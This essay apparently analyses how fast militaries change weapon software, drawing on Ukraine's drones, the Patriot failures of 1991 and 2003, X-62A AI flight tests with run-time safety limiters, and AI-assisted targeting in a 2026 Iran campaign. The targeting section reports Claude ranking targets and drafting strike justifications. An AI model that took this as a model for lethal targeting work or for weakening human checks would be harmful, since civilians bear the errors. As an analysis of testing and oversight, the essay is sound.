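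Salinas and LeVay used to call drones a revolution but no longer do. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they argue that drones thrive in Ukraine because the Russian army could not coordinate tanks, infantry and aircraft, and so the front froze. Against an army that could, they expect drones to be a deadly nuisance. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because the states that had once trained good infantry had collapsed. They may be right, but neither army in this war can test their prediction.

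Both camps predict a front that barely moves, so it is hard to choose between them from the map alone. Zagorodnyuk expects this because drones favour the defender, and Biddle because deep defences do. They differ about what happens when a defence is thin. Commanders quoted by CSIS describe Ukrainian positions up to 1,000 metres apart, generally with nothing behind them. On Biddle's account, an attacker should break through such a line. Russian teams did get through, but in 2026 their gains came to almost nothing, most likely because drones covered the gaps. The breakthrough at Pokrovsk came when fog had blinded most of the drones.

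This supports Zagorodnyuk but doesn't refute Biddle, who could reply that a zone 30 km deep in which drones attack anything that moves is another form of deep defence. Both would then be describing the same thing. Neither gives a reason to think that the faster side will break through. Zagorodnyuk warns that armies which fail to adapt may be preparing for "a form of war that has lost its decisiveness", which is hard to reconcile with his own claim that fast adaptation brings a decisive advantage.

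### Aid, manpower, missiles and terrain

Several other things changed along with each side's speed, and some of them could account for the movements of the front by themselves.

Foreign help is probably the largest other factor. An article in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours American military restraint, calls access to US satellite surveillance and to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, a decisive advantage for Ukraine. In February 2026, the month Ukraine retook 200 km², it also restricted Russia's use of Starlink on long-range drones. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the gain largely to Ukraine's own drones and do not discuss the restriction. If the restriction caused much of the gain, that part came from control over another party's network, which faster updates would not have provided. The Hornet, which Horowitz and colleagues cite as a cheap and effective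 drone, is supplied by the United States. Both armies also buy parts from China, although the share of Ukrainian drones that depend on them had fallen to about 38% by 2025.

Success can make an army adapt faster, but Ukraine may have adapted faster because it was short of soldiers. Zagorodnyuk says that the lack of infantry pushed it to adopt uncrewed systems across the force sooner than it otherwise would have. If so, a simple comparison of the two armies would make speed look less useful than it is, since the faster army was also under greater pressure. Russia could make up for slower adaptation with more soldiers. By the General Staff's figures, it lost more than 228,000 killed or seriously wounded from July to November 2026. Whether Russia can replace them matters at least as much to the outcome as the next change in radio equipment.

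Ukraine's skill with small drones is of little use against missiles. A country can be ahead at the front and still lose its power stations to Iskander missiles if it runs out of interceptors.

Terrain and local conditions may best explain the results of any single month. In November Russia gained nearly 60 km² in the Kharkiv region and 80 around Donetsk, but lost about 40 around Dnipro and 60 around Sumy. The same two armies fought in all four places with broadly the same equipment, so a national difference in how fast they adapt cannot explain why the results varied. The ground, the number and quality of the units, and how well each side had dug in are better explanations. Ukraine's gains were also concentrated. President Zelensky claims that his forces have retaken 875 km² around Oleksandrivka since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre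 y perdió terreno* (2026). If he is right, that is less than 1% of the land Russia holds.

### When both sides adapt

The formula from the first section shows why a deadlocked war is weak evidence about the value of speed. Suppose Ukraine needs four weeks to field a change, Russia needs twelve, and each takes eight weeks to counter the other's latest weapon. Ukraine is then clearly ahead, with a working edge 67% of the time compared with Russia's 40%. If the timing of the two cycles is unrelated, Ukraine alone has an edge 40% of the time and Russia alone 13%.

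If Russia also cuts its update cycle to four weeks, each side has a weapon the other cannot yet stop, while facing none itself, 22% of the time. Both have such a weapon 44% of the time. Ukraine's lead disappears although it works as fast as before, and its soldiers face a Russian weapon without a countermeasure 67% of the time instead of 40%. The map would show a stalemate, but speed would still matter, because if Ukraine then slowed to twelve weeks, Russia would have the lead that Ukraine had at the start.

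Speed could be necessary to avoid losing and still not be enough to win. The two swings of the war are consistent with that. Russia was ahead with fibre-optic drones in late 2024 and much of 2025 and took hundreds of square kilometres a month, but its advance stopped when Ukraine began hitting the Russian rear in 2026. Even Russia's better months were far from decisive, since at an assumed 400 km² a month it would have needed more than 12 years to occupy another tenth of Ukraine. Two swings are also weak evidence for a general theory, because aid, manpower and weather changed during each.

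Comparing individual sectors would be a better test than looking at the whole front. Brigades get new equipment at different times, so researchers could in principle compare sectors where units had received a new drone or countermeasure with neighbouring sectors where they had not. They would need to know when each side's units received it, how many they had, and how territory and losses changed over the following weeks. ISW's maps could show the changes in territory, but the delivery dates and losses are in the records of the two general staffs, and neither is likely to publish them while the war goes on.

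## Patriot errors in 1991 and 2003

Armies rarely publish what went wrong with a weapon while they are still fighting with it, but investigators have since documented two failures of Patriot, the air defence system Ukraine now relies on against ballistic missiles, in unusual detail. In 1991 a Patriot battery did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. A faster update could have helped the soldiers but would probably have done little for the aircrew.

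### A clock that ran slow

The US Army designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying over Europe at up to about Mach 2, and expected its crews to move every few hours. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries stayed in one place for days, defending ports and air bases against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes what followed.

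When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last sighting to predict where it will be next. The radar then processes only a small area of sky around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer keeps tracking it. Anything outside the gate is filtered out.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds to make its prediction. But a tenth has no exact value in binary, just as a third has none in decimals. The computer kept only 24 binary digits, so each tick came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour has 36,000 ticks, so the clock lost about 0.0034 seconds an hour. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to

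3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

At Mach 5 a Scud covers about 575 m in that time. The agency's own table gives 687 m, which implies a somewhat faster missile. Either distance was far too much, because the radar lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its size, which took about 20 hours:

| Hours without a restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
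| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

On 25 February 1991, Alpha Battery, one of six Patriot batteries around Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud and did not fire. The Scud hit a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an Associated Press report based on internal Army documents.

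### Fifteen days to deliver a fix

The Army had known about the fault for two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots, while American commanders refused them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli recordings in which the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times reported that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it may have taken two more days to reach Dhahran from within the country.

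The update cycle therefore took 15 days, five to produce the correction and ten to deliver it. That was fast for a missile defence system, and much faster than the six months or more that Ukraine seems to have waited in 2025. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Yet saving two days at any stage would probably have got the correction to Alpha Battery in time. The General Accounting Office does not say how much of the first five days went on testing, but Army officials blamed wartime transport for the slow delivery. The largest available saving was therefore in delivery, not testing.

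Restarting the computer, which reset its clock to zero, would also have fixed the problem without new software. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have meant twelve restarts over the 100 hours and taken at most 18 minutes in total. But Army officials assumed that no crew would leave the system on for so long, and they never used the Israeli data to work out when it would fail. The calculation is simple, since a gate that shifts 20% in eight hours shifts 50% in 20. On 21 February the Project Office warned crews about "very long run times", but it gave no number of hours. Alpha Battery's last run began on or shortly before that day, so a message telling crews to restart every eight hours would probably have been enough.

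Engineers could also have found the fault before the war by leaving the computer on for a day and checking its clock. Nobody had thought such a test necessary, because the requirement was for a system that moved every few hours. The Army ran an endurance test afterwards. In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) blames the distance between Patriot's users and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that the Army brought users in too late, when the design was already hard to change.

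Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the number of flights overloaded the US Air Force's planning software. Programmers at Kessel Run, the service's own software unit, repaired it within 12 hours. They tested their changes on a separate copy while liaison officers passed on what users needed. This example supports doing the same testing faster instead of doing less of it, although the stakes were lower. The worst outcome he describes is a transport plane taking off with no tanker to refuel it and landing in a country that would not accept its passengers.

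The corrected software might not have saved the barracks. Army investigators called the clock error the most likely explanation, but said nobody would ever know for sure. The battery would also have had to hit the Scud, and Patriot's record in that war is disputed. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army first claimed 45 interceptions out of 47, then lowered this to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. GAO later put the rate at 9% of the Scuds that Patriot engaged, and the Israeli military put it at 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute, in which two MIT scientists challenged the Army's official studies. If an interception would have saved all 28 soldiers, a timely update would have saved about 22 lives on average at the Army's rate for Saudi Arabia, but two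 or three at 9%.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of a classified review, called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them hurt anybody. But American Patriot units fired 11 times, and two of those times they fired at a friendly aircraft.

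On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic identification request, got no reply, and fired, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry, describes several faults that had to coincide.

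The computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, and its criteria, which were broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world, also fitted a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder, the radio that should have answered the identification request, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery might still have recognised the aircraft by an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

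The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on the weapons Iraq had or on false alarms. The crew could have been both fully trained, as the ministry says, and newly trained, as a US Central Command report cited by FlightGlobal said.

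*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 about ten days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began studying Patriot in the late 1970s. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

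The standby rule was a rapid adaptation. Commanders introduced it during the war to fix a problem they had just seen. It changed what an ordinary order did, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A simulator rehearsal with one false track would probably have exposed the danger. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

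Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

### What earlier tests had found

The Army had repeated warnings. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the findings were not included in operators' training. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that operational testing had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

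Tests could hardly have measured how often Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a test with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 0.5% chance of producing a shootdown. Misclassifications are much more common, however, because a wrong label leads to a shootdown only if the crew or the computer acts on it and nothing else intervenes. Pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

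Operational testing found the fault, but the Army failed to act on it. More testing is of little use to an army that ignores the results. Cutting the tests would have removed the warning without fixing the fault.

The shootdowns partly support the case for rapid iteration, since a known fault that survives several upgrades amounts to a very long update cycle. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on Iraq's known weapons, and releasing such a change before the invasion might have saved the Tornado. But the criteria were only one of eight contributory factors that the inquiry listed. The others were the rules for firing, crew training, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the faulty transponder, the flight routes and misleading instructions to aircrew. New software would have left most of these unchanged.

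### Why crews trusted the automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few harmless objects to confuse with a warhead, whereas Patriot monitors airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

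That changed in the Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step. Crews used the automatic mode against Scuds, and the Army came to trust it because it appeared to work. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but it had no effect. By 2003 the Army was teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Hawley is not a neutral judge of whether events proved him right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system.

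After the invasion, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how anyone could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can. Operators who mostly watch a screen get little practice at overruling the system, and they have the least time to think when it is wrong. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one. People who must quickly check an AI system's recommendations face much the same difficulty.

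Less automation can also lead to deaths. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley himself thinks a high level of automation is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, provided that crews know when to doubt it.

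The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, an operator has to consent to each engagement. It did what putting launchers on standby was meant to do, without the hazard that killed the F/A-18's pilot. The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not make their training much longer.

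The Army now tests Patriot's software for much longer than the five days it took to produce the 1991 correction. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, the user test of one later version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that crews still made errors like those of 2003 in operational tests of upgrades, particularly when something happened that they had not practised. DOT&E's head had already concluded from an earlier user test that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

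## The X-62A: fast software changes under flight limits

Engineers in the American X-62A programme made almost daily changes to the software that flew a fighter jet with pilots on board, and officials reported no breach of the training rules. By contrast, the Army tests new Patriot software for months.

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Its AI agents are programs that learn to fly by trial and error and then send the commands a pilot would send. They flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The programme made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes across 21 test flights, according to an Air Force announcement by Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The flights ran from December 2022 to September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024, citing the Defense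 Department).

That comes to about 4,800 lines per flight, but line counts are a crude measure. A line that engineers rewrite three times may count three times, and retraining a neural network changes its stored numbers without changing its code. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes near-daily reprogramming during three test windows, which gives a better idea of the pace.

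### From the simulator to a live opponent

In August 2020 DARPA had AI agents fight each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated matches, but according to The Washington Times (2024) nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore have won with turns that would have damaged a real jet. The team added structural limits before the live flights and flew the agents only once they were routinely safe in simulation.

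Installing an agent for the first time takes much longer than changing it. For a later series of tests, Lockheed Martin needed up to three months to fit its agent into the X-62A and complete the ground tests. Changes were much faster during a series of 12 flights in December 2022, which ACE shared with a programme on longer-range air combat. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers swapped one agent for another in minutes, and could update an agent with data from a flight and fly the new version within hours.

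The X-62A's first opponents were simulated. In September 2023 it faced a real F-16 with a human pilot, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot in the X-62A could switch the AI off at any time, but a second is little time to notice a bad turn and correct it.

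DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems in the December flights but "some differences" from simulation, which it does not describe. The team fed flight data back into the simulator so that the agents could train on it. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said in KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* that until you fly, "It's all guesswork", and that the longer it takes to find out, the longer it takes to get a useful system. This is an argument for flying early and often, and so for more testing.

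### How the limits work

The X-62A has a run-time limit, a separate mechanism that overrides the AI agent when the aircraft leaves set bounds. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run AI but left the core of the safety-trip system unchanged.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement as part of planning a different test, for which the X-62A was a candidate. The system limits experiments to a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than an F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the trips switch off the experimental software and the aircraft handles like an ordinary F-16 again.

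A trip takes control away all at once. Some newer limiters do it gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It needs three things:

- a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves
- a number that is positive when the aircraft is inside its limits and negative when it is outside
- a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn

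The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started the backup turn now. From that prediction it calculates *h*, the smallest safety margin along the way, also checking that the aircraft would complete the turn. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = e^(−*β* × *h*)

The constant *β* sets how early the limiter starts to act. When the margin reaches zero, *λ* is 1 and the backup turn takes over completely. If *h* is in seconds and *β* is 1, the backup command has a weight of less than 1% with five seconds of margin, 14% with two seconds, and 37% with one second. The pilot barely notices the limiter until the aircraft gets close to the boundary.

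In the test flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet. In another test, the limiter was supposed to keep the load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g. It never commanded a load outside that range, but the measured load briefly went over by a fraction of a g because the aircraft lagged slightly behind its commands. The proof of safety covers a simplified model in which such an overshoot could not happen, so engineers should set the limit some way inside the point of real danger.

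These flights tested the limiter against a person, not an AI agent. The 2024 paper *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* reports testing a similar limiter with a neural network in control, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Why the agent can change quickly

Without a limiter, a team that changes its agent has to show that the new version will never issue a fatal command in any situation it might face. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional testing of this kind could take hundreds of billions of hours. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

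With a limiter, the team has to show that the aircraft stays safe whatever the agent commands. That result still holds after the agent changes, so the team needs to repeat the work only when it changes the limiter, the aircraft or the flight conditions.

All 21 flights tested the same safety trips, but if engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, no single version can have flown many times. The flights are therefore much better evidence for the limits than for any particular agent. An agent could also stay safely within the limits and still lose every dogfight. Shield AI, one of the companies that built the agents, claims that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but outsiders can't check this because the results of the live dogfights are classified.

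An official in DARPA's video said that no one violated the training rules, which set out the safety and ethical norms for airmen. According to Kohler, the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. Neither statement covers the automatic trips. If these happened often, the agents were less reliable than the record suggests, although the method still worked.

ACE counts against (No better way), the premise that doing less testing is the best way to save time. DARPA says using the X-62A let it skip a phase with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more. The team was fast because it had an aircraft on which it could test a new agent the same day. But the "hours" between versions measure a test loop, which is shorter than an update cycle as defined here. No squadron was using the agents, no enemy was trying to defeat them, and a change did not have to reach hundreds of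 aircraft.

### Why a target is harder to limit than an altitude

ACE also had a test range to itself, an opponent who had agreed to the rules, and only one aircraft to change. A US Air Force test pilot complained in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested settings and adversaries who do not cooperate. Money and time could buy some of these. It is harder to get a clear definition of "unsafe" for choosing a target:

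| What must not happen | What the limiter has to measure | What it can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Flying too low | The aircraft's own height and path | Return to level flight |
| Overloading the airframe | The load in g | Cap the command |
| Colliding with another jet | Its distance and closing speed | Turn away |
| Attacking outside an agreed area | Position | Hold fire |
| Attacking the wrong target | What the target is, and whose | Hold fire |

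A limiter can use an altimeter to check height independently of the agent, but no instrument measures whether a van is carrying soldiers or a family. A limiter that checked this would have to recognise targets itself, so it would need the same testing as the software it was limiting. A fixed rule is not enough either, as the Tornado that matched Patriot's criteria showed.

The fallback is also less safe for weapons. An aircraft can almost always return to level flight, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. Holding fire is safe for a drone hunting trucks, but it can be fatal for an air defence battery with a ballistic missile coming towards it.

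The other limits still help because they reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose recognition software wrongly marks 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees as military. In an area with 200 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly mark an average of two per mission. If a geographic limit kept it to an area with ten, the average would fall to one every ten missions. The limit would make errors 20 times rarer without improving the software. But it would work only if people were right about where the civilians were, and the limiter cannot check that.

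The X-62A has begun to work with real sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that in tests ending in April 2026, its AI used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times over eight flights. The AI locked on to the T-38 without human help, whereas people had done this in the 2024 dogfights. This partly answers the test pilot's complaint, but finding a known trainer over a test range is much easier than deciding which of several aircraft is hostile. The Aviationist (2026) expects the X-62A's new radar to allow tests of whether agents can tell threats apart. The Air Force plans to finish installing the radar by the end of 2026 and to start more elaborate tests early in 2027.

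### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force is applying the lessons of ACE to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. These aircraft also separate the flight software, which handles the basics of flying, from the changeable "mission autonomy" software, which chooses manoeuvres to carry out a person's instructions. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of these aircraft, switched between two companies' mission software during a single flight.

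On 6 April 2026 a competing aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is part of the flight software, so the AI that chooses manoeuvres did not cause the crash. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

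The crash shows that the X-62A's method depends on a proven aircraft and safety system. ACE's engineers could change their agents within hours because the aircraft was an F-16 with safety trips that had worked for more than 20 years. The YFQ-42A had no such foundation, and a limiter that used the same wrong weight might not have saved it. The aircraft flew again on or shortly before 21 May, about 45 days after the crash. That period includes the safety review as well as the software fix, but it suggests that changes take much longer when the fault is in the layer that everything else relies on.

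Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response to the crash supported accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. This is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft flying from a desert airport. It also supports testing, because finding the fault during tests lowers the risk in operations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that airmen from an experimental unit flew the YFQ-44A in early April, so ordinary users as well as engineers were involved while the design could still change.

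Testing moved on to weapons in the autumn. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) described an F-22 directing a YFQ-44A in flight. On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The shot was a useful test of launching the missile, but the testers had created the target, so it could not show whether the software would mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

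The Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In a fleet that size, faults too rare to appear on one test aircraft would occur regularly. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 flying hours and each aircraft flies 200 hours a year. One aircraft would have this fault about once in 50 years, while a fleet of 500 would have it about ten times a year, with no safety pilot on board.

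## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American military leaves people to judge whether a building is a barracks or a school, because no limiter can. In 2026 it gave those people software that finds, ranks and describes possible targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, in what the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. On the first day, American missiles almost certainly hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab.

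American planners wanted to choose and strike targets faster than Iran could respond. This kind of speed is closer to Boyd's loop than to the update cycle of Ukraine's drone makers.

### What Maven and Claude did

The planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to spot objects in drone video. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target on the user's map or video. The user can compare weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same program.

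Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), listed its uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for striking them. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and did not itself recommend targets. Much of Maven predates language models, so it could probably have run without Claude, though perhaps more slowly.

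Replacing Claude tests how fast the Pentagon can change its software. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a contract dispute, but the military kept using it during the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said earlier in the year that he could not easily switch on other models in classified systems. By November he was saying that giving up Anthropic's models had not been hard.

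Several people are supposed to be involved before an AI system's suggestion leads to a strike. In the usual process, as Defense One describes it, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that must not be struck, such as schools. A specialist then matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for the units that will fire. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

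Cooper also said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike gave Bloomberg a more modest estimate, that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes instead of hours (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). Neither figure shows how long anyone spent checking a target.

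### Who counted the targets

Central Command says it struck 1,000 targets on the opening day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave "13,000 targets in 38 days" at a conference covered in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). The article calls these targets airstrikes, but more than one weapon can hit a single target, as happened at the school.

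American forces hit roughly 1,000 targets, but people often repeat that figure as the number of targets that AI found. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), for example, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The Washington Post's two unnamed sources, in a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, said that Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds of targets". Maven may have suggested anywhere from a fifth of the targets hit to nearly all of them.

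The pace also fell after the first day. Cooper reported more than 5,500 targets on 11 March, the war's twelfth day, which implies about 410 a day after the first. The remaining 7,500 took 26 days, or about 290 a day. The first day was therefore the busiest. Planners had prepared its target list in advance, and Iran had not yet had a chance to hide anything.

CSIS says the number of strikes on the first day was ten times what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces came close to half this pace in 2003, without Maven, the system cannot have multiplied the number of possible strikes by ten. The tenfold figure may instead describe how fast staff process targets, since an anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language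 models with a further fivefold gain.

### What the tempo achieved

The best official evidence for an advantage is the fall in Iranian attacks. On 10 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen 83% since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks 90%. If these figures are right, the campaign probably saved lives and interceptors. But Iran may have been holding missiles back, and nobody has shown how much of the fall came from choosing targets faster and how much from the large number of attacking aircraft and missiles.

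Officials told Bloomberg that planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The opening strikes did not achieve this, their most ambitious aim, and Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days. An Army report quoted in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes the first hours of Iran's response as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. One drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March.

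On 11 March, Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces then struck 7,500 more targets. Either he was wrong, or many later targets mattered less than the earlier ones. Defense One cites a similar complaint from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who sees "operational excellence" without a mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war. The 38-day campaign does not seem to have settled the conflict either. In October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote of a "continued pattern" of civilian casualties from American operations in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

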